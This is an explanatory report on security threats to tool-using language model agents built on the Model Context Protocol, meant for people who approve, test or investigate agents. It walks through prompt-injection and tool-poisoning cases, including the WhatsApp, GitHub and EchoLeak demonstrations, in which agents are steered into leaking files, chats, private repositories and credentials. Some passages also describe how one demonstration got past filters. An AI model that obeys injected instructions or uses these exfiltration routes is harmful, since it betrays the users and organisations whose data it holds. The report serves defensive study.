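# Security risks of tool-using language model agents and the shared vocabularies for describing them

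## How an agent calls tools, and who can influence it

A language model on its own produces text, but in a language model agent it also chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can call, such as one that reads files or sends mail. Work on agents sped up in 2023, when OpenAI introduced a structured way for a model to request an outside function, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou, Zhao et al., 2025). Platforms did this differently, so developers had to build and maintain a separate connection for each service. In November 2024, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. By May 2026, it was the de facto standard for doing so, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context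 Protocol (MCP)* (2026).

These connections also give outsiders new ways to influence what an agent does. Government agencies, industry groups and researchers have published lists naming them, for use by people who approve agents' tools, test agents or record what went wrong.

A small company's support staff might use an assistant of this kind to read customers' tickets, look up customer records and send mail. If they also want it to book call-backs, someone may propose connecting it to a scheduling server that another firm wrote and runs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar scenario. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a ticket-handling agent without thoroughly reviewing its privileges, and an attacker compromises the component and gains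 access to billing and refunds.

### The parts of MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation (2026) defines three participants by role. The host is the AI application, here the support assistant. The host creates one client for each server, and that client connects only to that server. A server is a program that offers tools and data, wherever it runs. The customer-records server might be a small program on the company's own machine, while the scheduling server runs on the supplier's. Authors sometimes divide the work differently. Hou and colleagues, for instance, have the client analyse what the user wants, a job that the official documentation gives to the host and its model.

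Servers can offer tools, resources and prompts. Tools are functions that do something, such as booking a slot. Resources are data for the model to read, such as a file or a database record. Prompts are ready-made templates for a request. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the user picks a prompt, typically from a menu, the application decides which resources to attach, and the model decides when to call a tool. The model's control over tool calls is why most of the security discussion concerns tools.

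### One call from start to finish

Suppose a customer writes that an invoice is wrong and asks for a phone call on Thursday afternoon.

Before anyone deals with the ticket, the client asks the scheduling server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a natural-language description of what the tool does and when to use it, and an input schema, which formally specifies the tool's parameters, their types and which are required. A booking tool might have a one-sentence description and a schema with parameters for a customer name, a phone number and a time. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and puts the entries in the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output. Hosts with very many tools may load entries only as needed.

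A member of staff now asks the assistant to work through the morning's tickets. The model has this request, the ticket and the tool descriptions in its context, and it produces a structured tool call that names the booking tool and fills in the parameters. So far nothing has happened outside the model. The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right client. The client then sends the server a message with the tool's exact name and the chosen values. The server runs the function and returns a result, usually text. The host adds the result to the conversation and the model continues from there, perhaps by calling the mail tool to confirm the time. Older accounts of this sequence begin with a handshake, which the July 2026 revision removed, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026).

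Ordinary software can use the schema to reject a phone number in the wrong format, but the schema cannot determine whether the call should happen at all. The tools specification of the Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that the host show the user the inputs first. A host can ignore these recommendations and still use the protocol. The NSA found that some implementations provide no way to add such approvals.

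### Who can put text before the model

The model chooses tools based on the text in its context, so it matters who wrote that text. The support assistant's context has more authors than its users might guess.

| Text in the context | Who writes it | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions) | The operator | The company's rules for handling tickets |
| User messages | Whoever uses the agent | Support staff |
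| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | The author of each server | The scheduling supplier, for the booking tool |
| Server instructions (optional advice on using a server) | The author of each server | The scheduling supplier again |
| Prompt templates | The author of the server; the user picks one | A menu item for summarising an account |
| Resources | Whoever wrote the file or record | The author of the refund policy |
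| Tool results and error messages | The server, and anyone whose words it passes on | Customers, through their tickets |
| Memory | Earlier runs of the agent, and whatever text fed them | Notes on past cases |

Server instructions are easy to overlook. A post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains that hosts may place them in the system prompt alongside the operator's own rules, though this varies by host. A host also cannot rely on the name a server reports, because the protocol does not verify it.

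Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *MCP-38*, a taxonomy of 38 threats to MCP systems, that an attacker who controls any text the model reads can influence the agent without touching its code. A customer with no login to any company system can do this through a ticket. The scheduling supplier can do it through a tool description, an attack called tool poisoning.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) keeps servers separate as programs. Under the design principles in its *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server, and the full history stays with the host. But the booking tool's description sits in the same context as the mail tool's, so a sentence from the scheduling supplier can affect what the assistant mails and to whom, even though the two servers never exchange a message.

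### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Older software had a similar problem, which developers have largely solved. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

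In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no place for such a fix. A model receives the operator's rules, the tool descriptions and the customer's ticket as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token. It has no internal mechanism for treating one part of the sequence as commands and another as content. Developers can mark which parts are data, train models to give priority to the real instructions, or try to detect suspicious passages. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. They can make attacks harder, but prompt injection may never be eliminated the way SQL injection can be. This argument is based on how current models work and is not a proof, but it gives an approver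 good reason to distrust any product whose supplier promises to stop prompt injection completely.

Prompt injection, a term from 2022, means getting a model to follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend. David C defines it from the developer's side rather than the attacker's, and faults developers who combine their own instructions with untrusted content and then trust the output as if the two were firmly separated.

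Prompt injection is direct when the instructions come from the person using the agent. In one Australian Signals Directorate scenario, an insider asks a software-updating agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Injection is indirect when the instructions are in content that the model retrieves. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV, knowing that a recruiter will use a model to score it.

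A customer's ticket that contains instructions for the support assistant is indirect injection, because staff use the assistant and the customer only writes text that it will read. If the company let customers chat with the assistant, the same words from the same customer would be direct injection. The label therefore describes how the instructions reached the assistant, and an incident report that gives only the label omits what the instructions were and what harm they caused.

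### Whose permissions a call uses

How much an injected instruction can do depends on what the agent's calls are allowed to do. Authorization is optional in MCP. When a remote server uses it, the client sends an access token, a digital pass, with each request and acts on behalf of a "resource owner", under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation explains that in practice this is the person whose calendar or account is being accessed. A local server instead takes its credentials from the environment, meaning the settings of the machine it runs on. Some clients act on their own behalf rather than for an individual user.

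The support assistant could easily mix these arrangements. Its records server might run locally with a database password, so every lookup would run with all of that database account's permissions, whichever employee asked. If the mail server holds a token from the support manager, it sends mail with the manager's authority. The scheduling server would need access to the staff calendar. None of these calls uses the customer's permissions, although a customer's ticket may have triggered them.

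Security specialists call this pattern a confused deputy. Someone with few rights misuses a trusted program to do what they could not do directly. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and repeats the rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The rule comes from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, while the support assistant had a ticket in its context, it could look up only what the customer was entitled to see and could not send mail on the manager's authority. An approver may reasonably relax the rule to avoid these limits, but should know that doing so gives up some protection.

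### Five terms for what can go wrong

People who approve and test agents need to distinguish between "threat", "vulnerability", "risk", "attack" and "incident", which people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. The usual starting point is the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

NIST defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets or individuals through an information system. One threat to the support company is that a customer's ticket could lead the assistant to mail out other customers' records.

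A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, according to NIST's *vulnerability* entry. Here, the vulnerability might be that the assistant can send mail to any address without anyone confirming it.

NIST defines risk as a measure that combines how likely the event is with how much harm it would do. ND-ISAC, an American information-sharing body for the defence industry, reproduces this definition in full. If the company thinks such a ticket is likely within the year and expects to lose its largest client after a leak, the risk is high. The risk falls if the assistant can send mail only to the address on the ticket, even though hostile customers are as common as before.

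An attack is a deliberate attempt to exploit a vulnerability, as when somebody sends the ticket. NIST's *threat source* entry separates intentional exploitation from situations that trigger a weakness by accident. For example, a customer could accidentally cause the same mailing by pasting in an old office memo that asks its readers to forward it.

ASPR's *Appendix B*, a glossary from the US health department, defines an incident as an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, or that breaches security policy. It would be an incident if the records reached a stranger, whether a hostile ticket or the memo caused it. A mailing that a member of staff stops at the last moment can also count, because the definition includes potential harm.

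The definitions of even these basic terms are not quite settled. NIST's glossary gives "negative risk" as a synonym for threat. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities, lists three NIST definitions of vulnerability, and only one expressly covers a weakness that could be triggered as well as exploited.

### Why three groups of people need the same words

Differences of that size matter when several people rely on each other's records. For example, the approver of the scheduling server might write "prompt injection: to be checked". The tester takes this to mean hostile tickets, tries several, and reports that the assistant withstood them. Months later, the supplier's tool description changes and the assistant begins sending customer details to an outside address. The incident handler files the case as a data leak. All three acted sensibly, but their records don't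 show that no one ever examined the tool descriptions, so the next approver of a similar server will probably write the same line.

Shen and colleagues found that studies of MCP also use overlapping or inconsistent terms for similar ideas, such as "name collision" in one place and "shadowing attack" in another. They object to using "prompt injection" as a catch-all because different mechanisms need different countermeasures. At the support company, screening tickets would not have caught the instructions in the tool description. If the approver had written "instructions in the booking tool's description", the tester would have known what to try, and the incident handler could have traced the leak to a threat the approver had already named.

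## Recognising threats carried in text the model reads

To write an entry as specific as "instructions in the booking tool's description", an approver needs to know who can write each piece of text, when the model reads it and how much of it the user sees. Six kinds of threat differ in these respects, but all of them work through language and need no flaw in any program's code.

| Threat | Who controls the text | When the model reads it | What the user usually sees |
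|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning: instructions in a tool's description or schema | The author of the server, or someone who has taken it over | When the host loads the tool list | A tool name, perhaps with a short summary |
| Instructions in tool results | Anyone whose words the tool returns | After a tool call | The agent's answer, often without the full result |
| Cross-server shadowing: one server's text changes how the agent uses another server's tools | The author of any connected server | Usually with the tool list | A call to a tool they trust |
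| Preference manipulation: wording that makes the model favour a tool | The author of the favoured tool | While it chooses between tools | A call to a plausible tool |
| Memory poisoning: false or hostile entries in the agent's stored notes | Whoever wrote the text that the agent saved | In later sessions | Nothing unusual, then or later |
| Harmful tool combination: harmless tools that together leak data | Usually an outsider who can write to something the agent reads | During a task that uses several tools | A series of calls that each look normal |

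### Instructions in descriptions and schemas

The term "tool poisoning" comes from *MCP Security Notification* (2025) by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security products for agents. The company defined it as a form of indirect prompt injection in which the instructions are in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user normally does not.

Its researchers tried this on Cursor, an AI coding program, using a tool that was presented as adding two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to collect private files from the user's machine and pass them to the tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full inputs, so the user seemed to be approving only an addition. The tool's server received the user's login keys and a settings file that typically holds credentials for other servers.

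The tool's code just added the numbers, so an approver who reviewed only the code would have found almost nothing wrong. This distinguishes tool poisoning from ordinary malicious software.

Attackers can also put instructions elsewhere in the schema, which Shen and colleagues call full schema poisoning. The model reads parameter titles and default values too, so an approver who checks only the main description can miss instructions placed there. A malicious default value can affect every later call while looking legitimate to monitoring systems, according to *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

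### Instructions in tool results

A non-malicious server can pass on hostile text that someone else wrote in a ticket, an email or a web page. This can cause the same harm as tool poisoning, such as leaked files or unwanted actions.

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes attacks that alter a tool's definition from attacks that alter the content the tool retrieves. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, makes a similar distinction. This matters to whoever approves a tool, because they can read its description beforehand but not content that doesn't exist yet, such as a ticket a customer will write later. For tool results, the approver can only ask who can write to the source and what the agent could do after reading it.

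The NSA warns that when one agent's output becomes another's input, the second agent may treat instructions hidden in it as commands. Whoever wrote the instructions could then be several steps away from the tool that does the damage, and the user may see only the final result.

### One server's text and another server's tools

In another Invariant Labs experiment, Cursor had access to a trusted mail server and a malicious server that offered an arithmetic tool. The arithmetic tool's description contained instructions about the mail tool. When the user asked Cursor to send an email to a particular person, Cursor sent it to the attacker.

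Cross-server shadowing usually relies on a poisoned tool description, but the harm occurs through a tool from a different server, such as a trusted mail tool. The agent need not call the malicious tool, so its log may show only the mail tool, and an incident handler could easily blame the wrong supplier. Shadowing makes the model misuse the right tool, unlike name spoofing, in which an attacker gives a tool a name like that of a trusted one so that the model calls the wrong tool.

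### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated shadowing a week after the company named tool poisoning. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a server of their own. Their server first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the tool's description, a change known as a rug pull. The new description changed how the agent sent WhatsApp messages.

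The agent then sent whatever part of the user's chat history was in the model's context to a number the researchers had chosen. The user still had to confirm the message, but the dialog showed only a raw phone number and what looked like a short greeting, with the rest of the text out of view. WhatsApp's encryption did not help, because the agent had the same access to the messages as the user. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have helped either, since the attack relied only on the model following the description.

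Two days later, the researchers added a test with no malicious server, in which the attacker needed only to know the user's WhatsApp number and send a message. When the agent listed the user's chats, it read that message and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder to carry out. The researchers suggest that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, perhaps because of how developers train the models, but they did not test this explanation.

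A tester who sees only "WhatsApp attack" in a record therefore can't tell whether to try a poisoned description or a hostile message. Both versions were demonstrations, and Invariant Labs reported no real victims. It announced no fix but advised users to be careful about connecting to untrusted servers.

### Descriptions that win selection

When several tools could do a job, the model chooses between them largely by their descriptions. A supplier can exploit this by filling a description with common search terms or unsupported claims of quality. Shen and colleagues call this a preference manipulation attack. In one of their scenarios, a payment tool is chosen this way and then works as expected while recording customers' payment details.

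Unlike tool poisoning, preference manipulation needs no instructions in the tool's description. Every sentence could pass for advertising, so a filter that looks for hidden commands may find nothing. This also makes it hard to distinguish marketing from an attack. If the favoured tool is otherwise legitimate, the user may only get a slightly worse service, but the harm is much greater if the tool also misuses the data it receives.

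Shen and colleagues support this category with a formal study and a benchmark, not a known incident. One of their recommendations is to limit the model to a trusted set of tools before it compares descriptions. An approver can do this without judging anyone's motives.

### Poisoned memory

Some agents save notes for later sessions. If an agent saves something from a hostile document, the model may later read it as part of its own record of past work. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that an agent finds during a routine web search and that changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. Nothing looks abnormal during the search or the later session.

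Chu calls this a production incident but names no organisation and gives no date, so the experimental evidence is firmer. In an attack called MINJA, researchers planted entries in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries. Other experiments that Chu reviews show that planted entries can redirect what an agent does across tasks. None of the benchmarks in the survey measures attacks that build up across sessions, so it is hard to tell how well any defence works against them.

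Hostile text in a tool result normally stops affecting the agent when the conversation ends. But if the text causes the agent to save a poisoned memory, that memory can affect later conversations, and deleting the original document does not remove it.

The support assistant keeps notes on past cases, based on tickets that customers write. Suppose a ticket leads the assistant to save a false contact address for a client. Staff answer and close the ticket. Three weeks later, a different employee asks the assistant to send that client a statement, and it uses the saved address. The statement goes to a stranger, but the employee sees what looks like an ordinary email to the client.

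A tester who starts every trial with an empty memory would never find this problem. The approver should ask what the assistant saves from tickets, who can correct it, and whether each note records its source. If the source isn't recorded, an incident handler might find the wrong address but be unable to trace it to the ticket.

### Harmless tools combined into a leak

Chu points out that authorised actions can combine to cause harm even when none is harmful alone. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) uses the well-known term "lethal trifecta" for the most dangerous combination: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) introduced the term "toxic agent flow" for an indirect prompt injection that sets off a harmful sequence of tool calls.

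An attack that leaks data through a combination of tools often begins with instructions in a tool result, so it is easy to confuse with prompt injection. The attacker influences the agent through the injected text, and the combination of tools allows data to leave. If an agent has no way to send data out, an injection might still make it delete files, but could not make it leak them by this route.

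The support assistant has all three parts of the trifecta even without the scheduling server, because it reads customers' tickets, looks up customer records and sends mail. A hostile ticket could therefore lead it to mail one customer's records to another. Staff would see it take its usual steps of reading a ticket, looking up a customer and sending an email, with only the record or recipient wrong.

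The Coalition for Secure AI describes a similar case involving Supabase, a database service. Researchers showed that text in a support ticket could lead an AI tool such as Cursor to expose private tables through a server with direct access to the database.

If the company approves each tool separately, no one may examine how they work in combination. A more useful entry would be "a customer's ticket could cause the assistant to look up another customer and mail out the result". A tester can use this entry to decide which tools to include, and the company can use it to find remedies, such as letting the assistant look up only the customer who wrote the ticket.

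### The GitHub case

In May 2025, Invariant Labs researchers connected Claude Desktop, an Anthropic application, to the official MCP server of GitHub, a website where programmers store code in public and private repositories. The server had access to an account with a public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the researchers posted one containing instructions to the model.

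They then made a harmless request about the public repository's issues. The agent read the hostile issue, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the name of a private project, the account holder's plans to move to South America and a salary.

No tool in this demonstration was malicious, and Invariant Labs found no fault in the server's code. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers suspected that many people always allow them. Developers can avoid the attack by carefully checking the agent's actions before approving them, according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

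The researchers staged the case in demonstration repositories and reported no real victims, but Shen and colleagues later presented it as a real-world incident in which attackers contributed malicious files. The NSA's later account blames the server's blanket access to the user's account and refers to "malicious or compromised tools", though the original attack didn't need any such tools. Broad access did make the leak possible, but an approver who looked only for untrustworthy tools would have missed the threat.

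Invariant Labs said that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by patching its server, and recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced a partial safeguard. Its remote server now scans the inputs of tool calls in public repositories and by default blocks any that contain exposed secrets, such as credentials. This could stop an agent from publishing an access key, but it probably would not have stopped the leak of the salary or the moving plans, because neither is a credential.

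### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how security researchers at Aim Labs extracted data from Copilot by sending an email.

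The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the outsider's email along with internal material. Instructions in the email led the model to put sensitive data into the web address of an image. The browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The attack got past a prompt injection filter, a step that removed external links, and limits on which sites the browser could contact. Copilot's answer did not have to mention the email as a source.

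The attacker had no access to Copilot. "Zero-click" here means that the victim never had to open a link or attachment. The victim still had to use Copilot at least occasionally, according to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the attack.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed a patch in May, a month before the public disclosure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft fixed the service on its own systems and reported no known exploitation against customers. The review also describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT Deep Research with access to a Gmail account. In ShadowLeak, the research agent's own service sent the request carrying the data, so the user's browser and their employer's monitoring might show no trace of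 it.

A checklist that covers only tools can miss attacks like EchoLeak. Displaying Copilot's answer in a browser was enough to send the data out, without a mail tool. An approver should ask about every route by which data can leave, including images and links.

Ravia classifies EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but argues that the field needs narrower terms. Aim Labs proposed "LLM scope violation" for cases in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares the term with "stack overflow", which names one kind of buffer overflow, an old type of memory error. The narrower name helped developers build a defence for that kind. Aim Labs sells protection against the threat it named, but the argument for more precise terms still holds.

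### Whether this kind of attack is new

Shen and colleagues call attacks through text a structurally new class "with no direct equivalent in classical software security", because they need not touch an agent's code. Chu makes a similar claim about poisoned memory and malicious MCP servers. The Coalition for Secure AI argues that older methods fall short because they assume that a system's components follow predefined logic, whereas natural language shapes what a model does.

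Others see prompt injection as an old mistake. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), Bruce Schneier compares it to a 1960s trick in which people made free calls by playing a particular tone into an AT&T pay phone. The trick worked because the telephone network carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices. CERT.at (2025), an Austrian computer emergency response team, uses the same example and says language models have added a new twist to the "never-ending story" of confusing data with code.

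The official records of EchoLeak also use established categories. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists it as command injection. Microsoft's more recent entry, reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, classifies it more broadly as injection. Even Shen and colleagues compare misleading tool names to typosquatting, the old practice of registering names that people might mistake for trusted ones.

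The claim that there is no equivalent is therefore too strong for the underlying fault, though it is more convincing for the remedy. Telephone companies eventually separated control signals from calls, but Schneier argues that developers cannot do the same with a language model, because much of its value comes from letting its input change what it does. David C reached a similar conclusion about prompt injection in the NCSC post.

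Separating instructions from data would not remove all six threats. A flattering tool description may contain no instruction, and a false address in the assistant's memory is not an instruction either. The model could treat both as data and still choose the wrong tool or write to the wrong person. Approvers therefore need older precautions that work even when the model is fooled, such as restricting which records it can read and where it can send them.

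## Recognising threats from permissions, server software and suppliers

Restricting what an agent can read and send works only if the permissions are narrow, the software enforces them and the supplier does not later make harmful changes to that software. Each of these conditions can fail even when no hostile text is involved. Most of these failures predate language models, though some work differently when a model decides which tool calls to make.

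### Permissions wider than the task

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies use the term "privilege compromise" when an agent gains more access than its job needs. This can result from careless setup as well as a break-in. For example, a calendar bot might be able to read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. Someone who later compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can change contracts and approve payments.

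Some software checks permissions at startup and then keeps using the result, which the agencies call a stale "allow" decision. If the support assistant worked this way, an employee who left the billing team at noon could still look up bills through it until someone restarted it.

MCP's rules can also lead to broad permissions. An access token carries scopes, which list what its holder may do. If a server does not specify which scopes an operation needs, the client requests every scope the server publishes, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. The reasoning is that a general-purpose client cannot determine which scopes matter, and that the user can decide on the consent screen. The same document lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. The scheduling server's developer therefore largely determines how much access the support assistant requests,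 so an approver should read the list of scopes before staff see the consent screen.

Security scanners can miss excessive permissions. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a note-taking server that needed access to the whole disk and another whose settings approved sensitive operations automatically. The study's MCP scanner flagged neither because it checked the tool descriptions and not the source code.

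### Stolen tokens and borrowed identities

MCP authorization relies on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The NSA points out that the core specification does not require these tokens to expire or be replaced, so a stolen one may stay useful for a long time. Theft is easier when an organisation never changes its keys or shares one key among several agents. Sharing a key also makes incidents harder to investigate, since the log cannot show which agent used it.

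A token can cause harm even if nobody steals it. In token passthrough, a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it without checking it. The service that receives the token may record the request under the wrong identity, and the request may bypass limits that the server should have applied. The MCP specification forbids token passthrough.

Some servers need to remember things between calls, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no built-in sessions, so these servers issue an identifier, called a state handle, that is passed back as an ordinary tool argument in later calls. If a server treats the handle as proof of identity, anyone who obtains or guesses it can see or change another user's data. MCP's term for this is state handle hijacking. Its guidance for versions up to November 2025 covers session hijacking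 instead, so older and newer records may use different names for similar problems.

Someone with an agent's stolen credentials can impersonate it. Monitoring software may not detect this, because the activity comes from a trusted identity and is permitted. Incident handlers need to distinguish impersonation from prompt injection, even though the logs can look the same. Replacing the support assistant's keys should lock out an impersonator, but it would not help after an injection, because the assistant itself made the calls with valid keys.

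Programs can also impersonate clients. A client on a user's machine may identify itself through a document on its developer's website, but the document doesn't prove which program on that machine is requesting access. The user could see a trusted application's name on the consent screen and give access to a different program.

### The confused deputy and its two senses

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to its own system directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When a user named the billing file, the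 compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy does not say whether the user meant any harm. The code that wrote the notes was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the company, but could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

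The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners from the other Five Eyes countries use "confused deputy" to describe what happens when a user with few privileges manipulates an agent with many. Their main example is the purchasing agent, although the attacker there gets in through a compromised tool.

The MCP guidance uses the term "confused deputy" mainly for a problem with consent. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to another company's service under one fixed identity. When a user consents to one client, the service may record this as consent for the proxy. An attacker's client can then use that recorded consent to bypass the service's consent screen and gain access as that user. This attack does not require a language model. The guidance also applies the term to token passthrough, in which a service trusts a forwarded token as if the MCP server had checked it.

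| Who uses the term | The deputy | The authority it misuses | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy | A compiler | The company's permission to write in a system directory | Capabilities |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | An agent with broad permissions | The agent's own permissions | Narrower permissions, checked at each call |
| Model Context Protocol | A proxy server | Consent the user gave to another client | Separate consent for each client |

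Both modern senses of "confused deputy" fit Hardy's idea, but they need different tests. A tester could record "confused deputy: passed" after checking a proxy's consent screens, without testing whether a customer's ticket can steer the support assistant. The record would be clearer if it named the deputy and the authority that could be misused.

Capabilities would probably help less with a language model than with Tymshare's compiler. The compiler's code could always use the user's capability for the notes and its own for the statistics, but a model with two capabilities chooses between them based on the text in its context, which an outsider may have written. Limiting the assistant to the customer whose ticket is open would still reduce the damage.

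### Flaws in server and client software

Command injection occurs when a program includes outside text in an instruction to the operating system, which then runs part of that text as a command. The NSA warns that flaws allowing attackers to run their own code can easily arise in MCP systems, and that security specialists generally consider these flaws high severity.

CVE-2025-6514 is a command injection flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote MCP servers. The flaw let a malicious server run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it through mcp-remote. Shen and colleagues cite it as an example of the danger of connecting to untrusted servers. Its CVE record lists a severity of 9.6 out of 10. Version 0.1.16 of mcp-remote fixed the flaw.

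CVE-2025-49596 affected MCP Inspector, which developers use to test servers they are building. According to the NSA, the program accepted unverified input, which allowed attackers to run code remotely. The flaw has a severity score of 9.4 in its CVE record and was fixed in version 0.14.1. It particularly endangered testers, who might have installed MCP Inspector as a precaution.

Neither attack required influencing a model, and users could protect themselves from both by installing the new version. However, a company that keeps records only of the tools its agent calls might not know it needs to update, because mcp-remote is a connector and MCP Inspector is a test program.

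Many similar flaws are public. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source servers, drawn from the CVE catalogue and from projects' security advisories and issue lists. The collection shows what goes wrong but not how often, because the researchers started from known problems.

MCP clients can also be vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to send requests to addresses the attacker cannot reach directly. During login, a client contacts web addresses that the server supplies. A malicious server could supply addresses inside the client's own network, and contacting them might expose cloud credentials. The MCP guidance recommends that clients block requests to private network addresses.

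### Lookalikes, altered packages and abandoned servers

A lookalike name can deceive a person or an agent. Hou and colleagues use "server name collision" for a malicious server whose name matches or resembles a trusted server's, such as "mcp-github" instead of "github-mcp". A user may install it by mistake. In a "tool name conflict", tools have the same or similar names and the agent may call the wrong one. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "squatting" for publishing malicious tools or agents under such names. An approver can catch a lookalike server before installation, but a conflict between tools may arise only when someone connects another server months later.

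Many of these conflicts are accidental. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers from two directories and found 775 tools with name collisions. The most common name, "search", appeared on 32 servers. MCP has no formal namespaces, which would tie each tool's name to its server. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works around this by adding an identifier to each name, while OpenAI's software for building agents raises an error. Testers should find out how their own host handles duplicate names, and incident handlers shouldn't treat a duplicate as proof of an attack.

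An attacker can also tamper with a genuine server. Setting up a server by hand takes some configuration, so people have written unofficial installers that do it in one step. Hou and colleagues warn that these installers can deliver altered packages, and that most of their users rarely review the code. Malicious code may also be in a component that the server's developer took from someone else. Hasan and colleagues cite a 2025 attack in which three malicious packages stole credentials from thousands of users of Cursor, the AI coding program.

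An abandoned server can become dangerous without any tampering, because nobody fixes newly discovered flaws. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) found many active projects but also many outdated or oversized ones. Hasan and colleagues found a more encouraging median of 5.5 code changes a week, but they excluded projects with fewer than ten GitHub stars, which probably removed many abandoned ones. Even a well-maintained server can be unsafe if a user goes back to an old version for compatibility, or if an installer supplies an outdated copy.

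A server's popularity is not a reliable substitute for inspecting it. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, a security vendor's analysis of 9,695 servers, found that servers with verification badges had nearly as many security issues on average as those without. By contrast, Hasan and colleagues' code scanner found no vulnerabilities in servers that companies maintain for their own products, but their sample included only 61 of these.

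### Why a clean inspection does not cover later versions

A rug pull can be any change that makes an approved tool or server harmful, such as the swapped tool description in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. Published lists classify rug pulls differently, but the basic problem is that the supplier can still change a tool or server after it is approved.

Clients get tool descriptions from the server, so the model may read a different description from the one the approver saw. Microsoft says servers can change their tool lists at any time, although only 226 of the servers it surveyed declared that they could. The NSA found that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval, and that users often do not know.

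How long an inspection remains useful depends partly on where the server runs. With a local server, the support company can keep the exact version it inspected, including all its components, and delay updates until someone has checked them, although this also delays security fixes. The scheduling server runs on the supplier's machines, so the company cannot keep an old version. The supplier can replace the code overnight under the same name and address, so the company's inspection shows only how the service behaved on the day of the test.

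Even an honest supplier can introduce a threat if an attacker takes over its systems or a routine update brings in a compromised component. Old permissions can also survive an update, so a key that the company has revoked may still work.

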